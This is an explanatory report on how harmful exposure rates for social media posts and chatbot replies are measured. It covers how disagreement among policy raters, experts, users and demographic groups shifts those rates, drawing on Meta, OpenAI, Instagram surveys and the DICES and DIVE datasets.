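# Harmful exposure rates when people disagree about what is harmful

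## What does a harmful exposure rate count, and who decides what is harmful?

A harmful exposure rate is the share of exposures, in a stated period or test, that a labeller marked harmful. An exposure is one occasion when a person encounters an item on an online service, such as a post in a feed, a private message or a chatbot's reply. Social media companies publish these rates as "prevalence", and AI companies now publish comparable rates for their models' replies. Both use them to judge safeguards, meaning the filters, classifiers, training methods and product changes intended to reduce harm. Labellers may be people or software, and competent labellers often disagree.

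Facebook explained in 2019 that the measure counts views instead of posts because a post that nobody sees harms nobody, and a few posts go viral while many others find no audience. The company compares the result to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. It samples the content that people saw and labels it to find how much should not have been there. A post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one view. The figure includes violating posts that people saw before anyone caught them, posts still waiting for review, posts that reviewers wrongly left up, and posts that nobody detected or reported.

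At the image-sharing platform Pinterest, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, write the same quantity as a formula:

θ = Σ CⱼYⱼ / Σ Cⱼ

Each item j has Cⱼ exposures and a label Yⱼ, which is 1 if the item is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. In an invented example, a platform showed only four posts in one day.

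| Post | Exposures (C) | Label (Y) | C × Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football clip | 9,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Joke about a religious group | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| Threat against a named person | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| Post encouraging self-harm | 20 | 1 | 20 |

Of the 10,000 exposures, 100 are harmful, so θ is 1%, even though half the posts are harmful. Suppose a second labeller, just as competent, considers the joke harmful too. Because the joke is a popular post, the numerator rises to 1,000 and the rate to 10%. The joke is a contested item, one that a substantial share of competent raters would call harmful and a substantial share would not. The exposure counts come from server logs, so the two labellers agree on C and disagree only about Y.

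### Views, people and test cases

Even when every label is settled, a rate can look small or large depending on whether it counts views or people. Suppose that 0.05% of views are harmful and each person sees 1,000 items a week. If each view carries the same independent risk, the chance of seeing no harmful items in a week is 0.9995 to the power of 1,000, or about 61%. About 39% of people therefore see at least one in a week, and about 86% do over four weeks.

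Independence is probably a poor assumption, since feeds recommend more of what a person has already watched. The average in this example is half a harmful view per person per week. If all of those views fell on 2% of users, each of them would see 25 harmful items a week and everyone else would see none, but the rate would still be 0.05%. Working out how many people are affected from the share of harmful views requires knowing how those views cluster among users.

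The figure of 0.05% is close to real ones. In *Making Social Media Safer Requires Meaningful Transparency*, Motyl, Allen and colleagues (2024) object to Instagram's statement that suicide and self-injury content makes up less than 0.05% of views. They point out that users can see thousands of items a month, so a tiny share can still amount to hundreds of millions of exposures. They want companies to disclose total exposures, the number of people exposed, and the number exposed heavily. They were writing for the Integrity Institute, a professional body for people who work on platform safety. Platforms can already count both views and viewers for ordinary content. Under the rules of Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report*, a person who looks at the same post every morning for a week adds seven views and one viewer.

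OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives shares of both users and messages for the same problems. It estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the estimates were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These figures describe what users wrote, though readers could easily mistake them for rates of harmful replies.

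The denominator can also be search results rather than everyday use. *Assessment of Discoverability Metrics for Harmful Content*, from CSMR, a social media research centre at the University of Michigan, examines a measure by the company TrustLab. Human agents search for a chosen list of sensitive topics, and the measure is the fraction of the top five results that are harmful. It shows how easily people can find harmful material when they look for it, which most users don't do.

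AI companies often report a failure rate on a test built from hard cases. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, OpenAI scored its updated GPT-5 model as compliant with the desired behaviour 92% of the time, against 27% for the previous version. The 8% failure rate is high beside the percentages above, but OpenAI had picked conversations likely to draw out bad replies, and it warned that the error rates did not represent average traffic. Such a test is good for comparing two models, because failures are common enough to count. Turning its result into an exposure rate would require knowing how often such cases occur. If they made up 0.1% of replies, an 8% failure rate on them would add 0.008 percentage points to the overall rate.

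OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives both kinds of figure: results on a benchmark of deliberately difficult prompts and a forecast for live use. To make the forecast, OpenAI took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow such use of their data, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and labelled the results automatically. It expected about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns to violate its harassment policy, and forecast a rate of 0.02% for disallowed replies about mental health. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* still uses difficult cases, comparing that later model with GPT-5.6 on challenging requests drawn from production.

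### Who supplies the label

Most published rates depend on policy raters, people trained to apply a company's written rules. YouTube, for example, calculates the Violative View Rate in Google's *Transparency Report* by sampling views, sending the videos to reviewers and adding up their decisions. Google notes that the rate will rise if the guidelines expand to cover a new type of content, which would happen even if what people watch stayed the same. Policy raters also make mistakes. Meta acknowledges this about its own labellers in *Precision* (2025), which describes how it estimates the share of its removals that were correct. It may therefore have two people review an item, with a third to break ties.

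Domain experts usually decide what is harmful when the judgment depends on specialist knowledge. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 model responses about serious mental health situations. Their professional training did not remove disagreement. Any two of these experts agreed on whether a response was desirable between 71% and 77% of the time.

A third source is the general public, through panels of recruited raters who had no part in the original exchange. A fourth is the people who encountered the material themselves, who tend to apply a much wider idea of harm than a platform's rulebook. *How User Experience Metrics complement "Content that Requires Enforcement"* makes this point using the Neely Social Media Index, a survey of a nationally representative sample of US adults. Twitter had stated that more than 99% of the content people saw there was "healthy".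 In the survey, 23% of Twitter users reported seeing, within four weeks, content that they believed could increase hate, fear or anger between groups. Asked for examples of content that was bad for the world, users described misogyny, constant arguing and misleading political posts. Most of this probably broke no rule, and the Neely team would not want companies to remove it. Both figures could be accurate, because the first is a share of content seen and the second is a share of users, and they rely on different definitions of harm.

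A larger gap of the same sort appeared in a court filing about Instagram. Rozen (2026) reports in *Meta survey found 19% of young teen Instagram users saw unwanted nude* that nearly one in five users aged 13 to 15 told Meta they had seen nudity or sexual images they did not want to see. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put adult nudity and sexual activity at 0.09% to 0.11% of Instagram views in the last quarter of 2025, a figure that had moved after changes to reviewer training. Both figures can be true, because the survey counted young teenagers and relied on their own judgement, while the prevalence figure counts views by all users and relies on policy raters. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that most of the explicit images came through private messages, which the company has privacy reasons not to inspect. He also called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic".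 Such surveys do depend on memory and on how respondents read the question, but sampling posts cannot establish whether an image was unwanted.

The newest labellers are model judges, language models that label items in place of people. Pinterest uses one for its daily measurements, and Meta announced in March 2026 that AI tools would help measure prevalence in its next reports. People still have to define harm for a model judge. At Pinterest, specialists in the company's policies review the model's instructions and provide the labels that the company uses to check it.

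The law does not settle who should do the labelling either. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) point out in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that the Act leaves open which ground truth a platform should measure accuracy against, so a company could choose whichever suits it best.

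### Asking for a view or asking for a ruling

The same person may label an item differently depending on the instructions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive labelling, which asks raters for their own view, from prescriptive labelling, which asks them to apply someone else's rule. A descriptive rate is close to an opinion survey, so it needs raters who resemble the population of interest, which can mean dozens or hundreds of people for one item. A prescriptive rate estimates how often people met material that broke a particular rule. Whoever wrote the rule has decided what is harmful, and the raters' task is to apply it consistently.

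To test how much instructions matter, Röttger and colleagues split 60 raters into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. Raters in the descriptive group said whether they personally found each post hateful. Those in the prescriptive group judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The control group got the prescriptive question and a short definition, but no guidelines. Average agreement between raters was 73.9% in the descriptive group, 93.7% in the prescriptive group and 72.5% in the control group. The control result is the most useful for interpreting a published rate, because the short definition produced no more agreement than asking for personal opinions. The descriptive and control groups also did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about, so the control raters seem to have relied on their own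 views.

High agreement among raters using detailed guidelines is evidence that they can follow the guidelines, but not that the guidelines define harm correctly. A population that rejected that definition would also reject the resulting rate.

### Measuring labellers

Two standard measures describe how well a labeller performs, and both require a reference standard, the source of judgement treated as correct. Sensitivity, or recall in computer science, is the share of harmful items that the labeller marks harmful. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the labeller marks harmful. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 exposures are harmful by the reference standard. A labeller who flags 16 of those 20 and 49 of the 980 harmless ones has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, and would report a harmful exposure rate of 6.5% instead of 2%. If the reference standard were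 clinicians instead of a policy team, the same labeller's sensitivity and false positive rate could be quite different, even with the same labels.

Plain accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is misleading here. A labeller who called all 1,000 exposures harmless would be right 98% of the time but would find no harm. Wei and colleagues therefore argue for reading "accuracy" in the European law as recall together with precision, the share of flagged items that are violations.

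Where no reference standard exists, one can still compare labellers with each other. Raw agreement has the same weakness as accuracy, because two people who rarely call anything harmful will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement to expect if each rater handed out labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Let raters A and B label 1,000 items, with these results:

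| | B: harmful | B: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 5 | 15 |
| A: harmless | 15 | 965 |

The two labellers agree on 970 of the 1,000 items, so pₒ is 0.97. Each calls 2% of items harmful, so pₑ is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9608. Kappa is 0.0092 / 0.0392, or about 0.23. Of the 35 items that at least one of them calls harmful, they agree on five. If every item had equal exposure, both would still report a rate of 2%, so matching rates don't show that two labellers are counting the same items.

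Krippendorff's alpha, which rests on a similar idea, is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, missing labels and graded scales. For the table above, it is almost equal to kappa. Fleiss' kappa also handles larger panels, where a panel is the set of raters who label the same item. Using Fleiss' kappa, Röttger and colleagues found agreement of 0.20 in the descriptive group, 0.78 in the prescriptive group and 0.15 in the control group. The descriptive group's kappa implies that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement, compared with the 73.9% observed. They add that a low value in descriptive labelling does not count against the raters, since it may only show how subjective the question is.

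For the clinicians too, agreement of 74% between two experts gives a kappa of 0.48 if each marks half the replies undesirable, but it is slightly worse than chance if each marks only 15% of them undesirable.

Kappa can fall sharply when harm is rare, even if the raters are just as accurate. Suppose two raters each have a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and make their errors independently. On a test set in which half the items are harmful, they agree 90% of the time and their kappa is 0.80. On live traffic in which one item in 1,000 is harmful, their raw agreement rises to 98% but their kappa falls to 0.07. Kappa falls because nearly everything they flag is a false alarm, and they seldom flag the same harmless item. An agreement figure from a balanced test set is therefore weak evidence of how the same raters would perform on a sample of ordinary views.

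## Has a reported rate ever moved because the labelling changed?

In four reports since 2024, Meta has attributed a rise in a published rate for Facebook or Instagram to changes in how it labels or measures harmful content. In those cases the unit and the written policy apparently stayed the same while the raters changed. Most other gaps between published figures are harder to explain, because two rates for the same problem may count different units, such as views and people, and often also differ in their definition of harm and their raters.

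### Meta's retrained reviewers

In the first of the four cases, the rate for graphic violence on Facebook rose in the second quarter of 2024. Meta explained in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) that it had trained its labellers to recognise violations more accurately, and that the higher figure did not mean there was more violating content on the platform. A year later, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), the rate for adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram "appeared to increase" because of better measurement, although views of such content had not risen.

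In the third quarter of 2025, the reported rates of nudity and graphic violence rose on both Facebook and Instagram, and the rate of bullying and harassment rose on Facebook. In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta attributed these increases "largely" to reviewer training and new review workflows, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. In March 2026 Meta gave the same explanation for a rise in nudity on Instagram from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. The March report covers two quarters, so some of this may be the rise that Meta had already announced in December.

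The midpoint of the reported range rose by about half. Suppose that what people saw did not change. If the retrained reviewers differ from the old ones only in missing fewer violations, the old reviewers were finding about 65% of what the new ones find, and the new rate is closer to the truth. But the rate would rise by the same amount if the new reviewers wrongly flagged an extra 35 harmless views in every 100,000, and it would then be further from the truth.

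Meta describes the change as an improvement, and it may well be right, since such training is meant to make reviewers follow the written policy. But a reader cannot confirm this from the rate. Meta could test it by having the retrained reviewers relabel a stored sample from an earlier quarter, which would keep the content fixed. Its announcements include no results from such a comparison.

The word "largely" also allows for some real increase in late 2025. Meta had announced steps that January to allow more speech and make fewer enforcement mistakes, and it blamed its efforts to reduce mistakes for a second-quarter rise in graphic violence on Facebook. Enforcement and labelling therefore both changed that year. The trade site Social Media Today found it hard to say whether the third-quarter rises mattered, because Meta said they came from a change in method.

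### AI tools in the measurement

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which covers the first half of 2026, is the first due to reflect the company's use of AI tools to measure prevalence. In the overview, Meta credits language models with lowering the nudity rate on Facebook by closing gaps in enforcement, and attributes a rise in graphic violence on both platforms to real-world events. The overview does not mention a change in measurement. If AI tools did start labelling the samples during those months, readers would need to know when they started and how large any resulting jump was before comparing 2026 with 2025.

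Meta does not list Instagram nudity among its exceptions for early 2026, so the rate seems to have stayed near its new, higher level. That fits a lasting change in labelling better than a brief surge of nudity, although a lasting real increase would also have kept the rate high.

The table sets the labelling changes beside the other causes that Meta has given.

| Period | Category and platform | Reported change | Meta's explanation |
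|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2024 | Graphic violence, Facebook | Up | Better training of labellers |
| Q2 2025 | Nudity, Instagram | Up | Better measurement |
| Q2 2025 | Graphic violence, Facebook | Up | Efforts to reduce enforcement mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | Nudity and graphic violence, both platforms; bullying, Facebook | Up | Largely reviewer training and workflows |
| Q4 2025 | Nudity, Instagram | 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% | Reviewer training and workflows |
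| Q4 2025 | Graphic violence, Facebook | 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | Nudity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% | Language models in enforcement |
| Q2 2026 | Graphic violence, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |
| Q2 2026 | Graphic violence, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15% | Real-world events |

The labelling change for Instagram nudity moved the reported rate by about 0.035 percentage points. Meta credits its language models with reducing the rate for Facebook nudity by 0.03 points, and its adjusted detection technology with reducing the rate for graphic violence by 0.04 points. Retraining reviewers can therefore move a rate about as much as a successful safeguard. Someone who saw only the Instagram numbers could easily have concluded that a safeguard had failed.

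Using the same AI model for enforcement and measurement can also make the reported rate too low. Suppose 100 in every 100,000 views show nudity that breaks the rules, and a model can detect 70 of them. Once the model has removed those posts, trained reviewers would still count about 30 harmful views. The same model, used as the labeller, would count none, because it misclassifies the remaining violations as harmless. Meta has not specified in these announcements whether it uses one model for both purposes. Labels from people outside the enforcement system would reveal the problem if it arose.

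### OpenAI's estimates of distress

In OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of distress among ChatGPT users, the unit and the definition sometimes change together. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. A user who hinted at suicidal thoughts without mentioning a plan could count towards the message figure but not the user figure.

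For psychosis or mania, the share of users is seven times the share of messages. The ratio is five for emotional attachment and three for suicide. The suicide ratio may be the smallest because the definition used for messages is wider, or because people who mention suicide send more messages about it. The published figures are not enough to separate the two explanations.

OpenAI's rates also depend on how severe a sign must be to count. Its written guide to mental health conversations includes less severe signs, such as isolated delusions, but its estimate of 0.07% of weekly users refers to possible emergencies related to psychosis or mania. Counting the less severe signs would produce a higher rate from the same conversations. The categories also overlap, so adding the three user figures to reach 0.37% would count some people more than once.

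OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can greatly change the reported numbers when events are this rare. If a detector wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 10,000, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.01%, equal to the reported message rate for psychosis or mania. The company expects its estimates to change as it refines its definitions and methods and as users' behaviour changes, and it warned that later measurements might not be comparable. Its 2026 forecast for mental health covers replies, while these estimates describe users, so the forecast does not update them.

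The 71–77% agreement rate described earlier measured how often clinicians agreed on the quality of ChatGPT's replies, not on whether users showed signs of psychosis, so it cannot be used as a margin of error for the 0.07%. OpenAI gave no agreement figure for the labels behind that estimate.

OpenAI described the effect of one model update on the replies themselves in three ways, and the table shows the reduction in undesirable replies by each measure. The middle column follows from the pass rates that OpenAI published. For example, mental health failures fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%.

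| Topic | Live traffic, compared with the August GPT-5 | Automated grader on difficult tests, compared with the previous GPT-5 | Clinicians on difficult conversations, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 94% | 42% |

The clinicians found the smallest improvement on every topic, in samples of 507 to 677. They may hold replies to a stricter standard than the automated grader. But they also compared the new model with a different predecessor and may have read different conversations. To isolate the effect of the labeller, OpenAI would need clinicians and the grader to score the same replies from the same pair of models.

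### Asking Instagram users

A company can also ask people directly what they have encountered, as Instagram did in the summer of 2021 with a random sample of its users. An internal presentation of the results (Instagram, 2024) later became public as a court exhibit. Instagram's existing survey concentrated on experiences that broke its policies, and the new one was meant to cover other causes of bad experiences as well.

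The survey covered 22 issues. Each respondent answered questions about five chosen at random, and could reply "yes" for the last seven days, "yes" for longer ago, or "no". 51.6% had experienced at least one of their five issues in the previous week. The list includes app crashes, excessive advertising and difficulty posting a picture alongside bullying, self-harm and unwanted sexual advances, so this figure is not a rate of harm. It also underestimates how many people had any of the 22 problems, since each person answered for only five.

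The results for single issues are more informative. Among users aged 13 to 15, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys had felt worse about themselves in the past week because of other people's posts. Boys of that age were more likely than girls to report being bullied (14.4% against 8.6%). The nudity question asked about images that users "didn't want to see" and is probably the source of the finding described earlier that nearly one in five of the youngest users had seen such images.

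Instagram also used the survey to test safeguards, by comparing ordinary users with a holdout group that did not receive one product team's changes from that half-year. Fewer of the ordinary users reported violent or disturbing images that bothered them, and the difference was statistically significant. Users' reports can therefore reflect a product change, even though each report is subjective.

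### Béjar's argument and Meta's reply

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook, worked on well-being at Instagram from 2019 to 2021. In November 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that Meta had misrepresented how often young users came to harm. Rappler quotes figures he had sent to the company's leaders, which showed that in the previous week 21.8% of users aged 13 to 15 had been bullied, 39.4% had experienced negative comparison with others, and 24.4% had received unwanted advances.

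Meta's researchers later revised the last figure to 13%. This nearly halved the rate, although what the teenagers had experienced hadn't changed. Instagram's presentation also gives much lower figures than Béjar's for bullying and negative comparison among boys and girls of that age, so the revision probably covered more than sexual advances. User surveys, like policy labels, depend on choices that someone makes after collecting the data.

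In testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, Béjar argued that companies should track harm by asking teenagers whether they had received an unwanted sexual advance in the last seven days, because "they are going to know". He did not rest his case on the exact percentages, and he thought the content of the message did not matter. The committee contrasted his data with a company figure for catching nearly 66% of bullying and harassment content before users reported it. Such a figure cannot include bullying that neither software nor users flagged.

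His argument is convincing for sexual advances because, as with unwanted images, only the recipient can say whether an advance was unwanted. Reviewers may also never see the message, because 68.6% of people who reported unwanted advances said the advances came through direct messages.

The argument is weaker for some of the survey's other questions. Instagram also asked users whether they had seen anything "false or misleading", and a person can answer that sincerely and still be wrong. Policy raters do not provide an alternative measure. When a UK parliamentary committee asked about misinformation, Meta (2026) replied that it could not provide prevalence figures in the same way as for content that breaks its Community Standards. It offered other data instead, such as the number of fake accounts it acted against on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025 (1.1 billion), which does not measure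 how much false information people saw.

Meta replied to Béjar that it was committed to protecting young people, according to a Reuters report carried by Rappler. It pointed to its support for the user surveys he had cited and to features such as anonymous notifications about potentially hurtful content. The disagreement is largely about which bad experiences Meta should count and act on, since Meta's reply does not dispute that users report many of them. Fortune (2023) gives examples of "borderline" posts, including sexually suggestive poses, profanity and gory images. A borderline post that breaks no rules is not counted in a policy-based rate, though a user may well remember it as a bad experience.

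### Surveys of teenagers across platforms

Researchers outside the companies have since built on Instagram's method. *What if Social Media Companies Competed on Safety, Like Car Companies?* (Haidt, Hancock and Lim, 2026) describes plans for a continuing US survey that asks teenagers about a standard list of harms on each platform. Haidt and Hancock disagree about how much social media contributes to the teenage mental health crisis, but they agree that the public lacks reliable data for comparing platforms.

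*Risks faced by teens online vary by platform, study shows* (Medzerian, 2026) describes a study published in JAMA Pediatrics in 2026 that covered 472 people aged 13 to 17 and 20 platforms, including email and text messaging. Unwanted contact and sexual advances were most common on Snapchat. Instagram tended to have more unwanted sexual images, more violent or disturbing images, and more content that made teenagers feel worse about themselves. TikTok disrupted sleep the most.

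An earlier version of the study shows how much a rate depends on the wording and scope of the question. In *Measurement of American adolescents’ experiences of online harms*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked teenagers about the previous four weeks. In that time 44.3% had witnessed harassment, but this figure combines online and offline experiences, so it isn't comparable with a platform's rate. Other harms were reported separately, with 13.5% of teenagers encountering unwanted sexual images online and 2.0% offline, and 10.5% encountering violent imagery online and 1.6% offline.

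Some harms in the study have no equivalent in a policy-based rate. For example, 42.8% of TikTok users said the platform disrupted their sleep, compared with 11.3% of text messaging users. A reviewer could label every video those TikTok users watched and find no violation, because the harm comes from how long and how late people watch.

User surveys can also report different rates because they define harmful content differently. The Molly Rose Foundation (2026), a British charity, surveyed 1,825 children at 21 schools and found that 34% had seen high-risk content about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders on major platforms in the previous week. Lee and colleagues found that 9.6% of US teenagers had seen content encouraging self-harm online in four weeks. The longer period should have made the American figure higher, but the British category is much broader. It covers types of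 content likely to count as harmful under the UK's Online Safety Act. The definition probably explains much of the gap, but perhaps not all of it, because the countries and recruitment methods also differ.

### How much of the gap comes from the unit?

For hate speech, counting people instead of views could account for the whole difference between policy rates and user surveys. Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, put hate speech at about 0.05% of views, in the same year as the Instagram survey. In that survey, the share of people who had witnessed discrimination in the past week was 19.5 percentage points higher in the most affected age group than in the least affected, so it was at least 19.5% in the most affected group. If every view carried the same independent risk, as in the earlier calculation, a person would have a 20% chance of seeing hate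 speech after about 450 views, or 64 a day for a week. Clustering would raise the number of views needed, and the two figures come from different platforms, but a rate of 0.05% of views is compatible with a fifth of people seeing hate speech in a given week.

Compatible figures may still count different things. Instagram asked users whether they had seen anyone discriminating against people because of their identity, while Facebook's reviewers applied a written policy on hate speech. A sexist joke that the policy allowed would count only in the survey.

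For negative social comparison, the gap comes entirely from the definition of harm, not from whether the rate counts views or people. Holiday photographs that make someone else feel inadequate break no rule, so policy raters would record a rate of zero. That rate would stay at zero however many views each person had, yet 27.4% of younger girls reported the experience.

For nudity, the conversion implies more exposure than teenagers report. At Instagram's rate of about 0.1% in late 2025, someone with an average, independent risk would have a 13.5% chance of seeing nudity after 145 views. Most teenagers who use the app probably see far more posts than that in four weeks, yet only 13.5% told Lee and colleagues that they had seen unwanted sexual images anywhere online. Adults may account for most of the views that contain nudity, and policy raters count images that the viewer sought out or barely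 noticed. Some respondents will also have forgotten what they saw or preferred not to mention it.

Companies could measure the effect of counting people rather than views by asking people how often they saw something. In a hypothetical week, 20% of users report seeing hate speech, on average 2.5 times, and the average user views 1,000 items. The implied rate is 0.20 × 2.5 / 1,000, or 0.05% of views, and any remaining difference from the policy rate would have to come from definitions, raters or memory. Instagram asked respondents about frequency in 2021, but it treated every answer of ten or more as exactly ten when calculating averages, so its figures understate exposure among the people who saw the most.

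## Do people from different groups label harm differently, and by how much?

People from different groups do label harm differently, but the average differences between men and women, or between broad age and ethnic groups, are usually small compared with the disagreement within each group. The differences are larger for some combinations of traits, and they also depend on the content. Changing who labels the items can therefore change a harmful exposure rate, even if the items and the question stay the same.

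Detecting differences between groups takes far more raters than usual. Often only three to five people label each item, so a group may have only one rater, and researchers cannot tell whether that person's opinion is typical of the group.

### Chatbot conversations

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked large, deliberately mixed panels to label the safety of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The larger of their two collections has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 labels from raters in India and the United States. For the smaller one, 123 raters in the United States all labelled the same 350 conversations. The researchers discarded 19 raters' labels, for instance because they had answered suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label. Of the 36,400 labels from the remaining 104 raters, just over 60%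 were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

Each label combined a rater's answers to 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a single "yes" was enough to label the whole conversation unsafe. This rule magnifies small differences between raters. Suppose one rater wrongly answers "yes" to 2% of questions and another to 3%, with independent errors. The first would label 28% of harmless conversations unsafe, and the second would label 39% unsafe.

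To find out which groups shared a view of these 350 conversations, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, devised a group association index:

index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

The index divides Krippendorff's alpha among a group's members by a version of alpha that pairs each member with outsiders. At 1, members agree with outsiders as much as with each other. A higher value suggests a view that members share and outsiders do not. Below 1, members agree with outsiders more than with each other. White men had an agreement of 0.218 among themselves and 0.173 with everyone else, so their index was 1.26. For Asian women, the figures were 0.073 and 0.134, and the index was 0.54.

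To test whether the results could be due to chance, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the raters' demographic profiles and recalculated the index for the resulting random groups. Neither age nor gender alone had a significant effect. After a correction for the number of groups tested, only the index for White men remained significant, and that group had just nine members.

A group can stand apart by calling more items harmful, fewer items harmful, or the same number of different items, so the index doesn't show whether a group is stricter or more lenient. White men were more lenient, choosing "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, compared with about two to one in the whole pool. Excluding unsure answers and weighting every conversation and every label equally, their harmful rate is about 25%, compared with 33% for the whole pool. On the same assumptions, the panel's rate would be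 about 30% if White men made up half of the raters instead of 9%.

How united a group looks can also depend on the measure of agreement. On average, 74% of White raters chose their group's most popular answer, the highest figure of the five ethnic groups. But their alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was tied for the lowest at 0.145.

### AI-generated images

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, took a similar approach to images. Their dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 pairs, each made up of a written prompt and the image an AI model produced from it. They recruited raters in the United States and the United Kingdom in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. The 637 people who passed the quality checks each saw about 50 pairs, so each pair received about 32 responses. The categories are coarse. The "East Asian"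 group, for example, also includes people from the Middle East.

The pairs came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public contest in which people submitted harmless-looking prompts that led to harmful images. Five policy raters had already judged each entry, and Rastogi and colleagues gave priority to pairs that had split opinion. There weren't enough evenly split pairs, and for 366 of the 1,000, only the submitter had called the pair unsafe. Clear violations, which the submitter and all five raters had called unsafe, made up 44% of the original entries but only 5.5% of the pairs in DIVE. The dataset is therefore good for studying disagreement, but it probably overstates how much people disagree about ordinary images. Overall reliability (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.24.

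Raters scored each image from 0 to 4 twice, first for how harmful they found it themselves and then for how harmful others would find it. The table gives the average scores.

| Raters | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Latino | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
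| Gen X (44 and over) | 0.96 | 1.27 |
| Millennial (28–43) | 0.96 | 1.30 |
| Gen Z (18–27) | 0.97 | 1.28 |

Rastogi and colleagues also express the gaps as probabilities. For harm to self, the probability that a random score from a woman is higher than one from a man of the same age band and ethnicity, both for images on the same topic, is 0.55, counting a tie as half. It would be 0.5 if gender made no difference and 1 if every woman's score exceeded every man's. A value of 0.55 could mean, for example, that the two scores are equal half the time, the woman's is higher 30% of the time and the man's is higher 20% of the time.

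The probability that a Black rater's score exceeds a White rater's is 0.57. The probability that a Gen Z rater's score exceeds a Gen X rater's is 0.503, a difference that is statistically significant in a dataset this large but too small to matter in practice.

When raters judged harm to others, all three gaps narrowed, to 0.52 for gender, 0.53 for ethnicity and 0.502 for age. Average scores rose in every group. People from different groups apparently agree more about what others would object to than about what bothers them personally. A company that asked about harm to others would probably report more harm, and its result would depend less on who was on the panel.

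Average scores may differ between groups partly because people use the five-point scale differently. *Nuanced Safety in Generative AI* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether higher scores from each group went with more "unsafe" labels from the policy raters. The link was weakest for Latino and East Asian raters. As East Asian raters' scores rose from 1 to 3, the share of "unsafe" labels did not rise consistently, so a 3 from one group may not mean the same as a 3 from another. But the test uses the policy raters' labels as the standard, so a group with a different idea of harm would also show a weak link.

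The highest index in DIVE came from combining race and age. Black Gen Z raters had an index of 1.38, with agreement of 0.326 among themselves and 0.235 with everyone else. The index was 1.12 for Black raters of all ages and 1.04 for Gen Z as a whole. No combination of age and gender had a significant result.

Even so, agreement within the broad groups ranged only from 0.23 to 0.27, close to the 0.24 for everyone together. Knowing someone's gender, age or ethnicity does little to help predict how they will label a particular image.

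### From a score gap to an exposure rate

Converting a probability of 0.55 into a rate requires a cut-off between safe and unsafe. Rastogi and colleagues applied one in a simulation. For each pair, they drew five scores at random from one group and five from all other raters, averaged each set and compared each average with the cut-off. They repeated this 100 times and counted the pairs that one side flagged and the other passed in at least half of the runs.

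Of the 450 pairs about bias, the Black, Latino and South Asian groups each flagged 24 to 28 (5% to 6%) that everyone else passed. White raters passed 17 that everyone else flagged. Women flagged 9 to 14 more pairs than men in each category (bias, explicit images and violence). Age made no large difference for explicit or violent images, but Gen Z raters flagged more pairs for bias than older raters did.

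To convert the result for bias into an exposure rate, suppose that 1% of a platform's exposures involve contested images like these, that each image gets the same number of views, that panels of five average their scores, and that Black raters flag everything the others flag. A panel of Black raters would then report a rate 0.05 to 0.06 percentage points higher than a panel of other raters. That difference is about as large as the entire hate speech rate Facebook reported in 2021.

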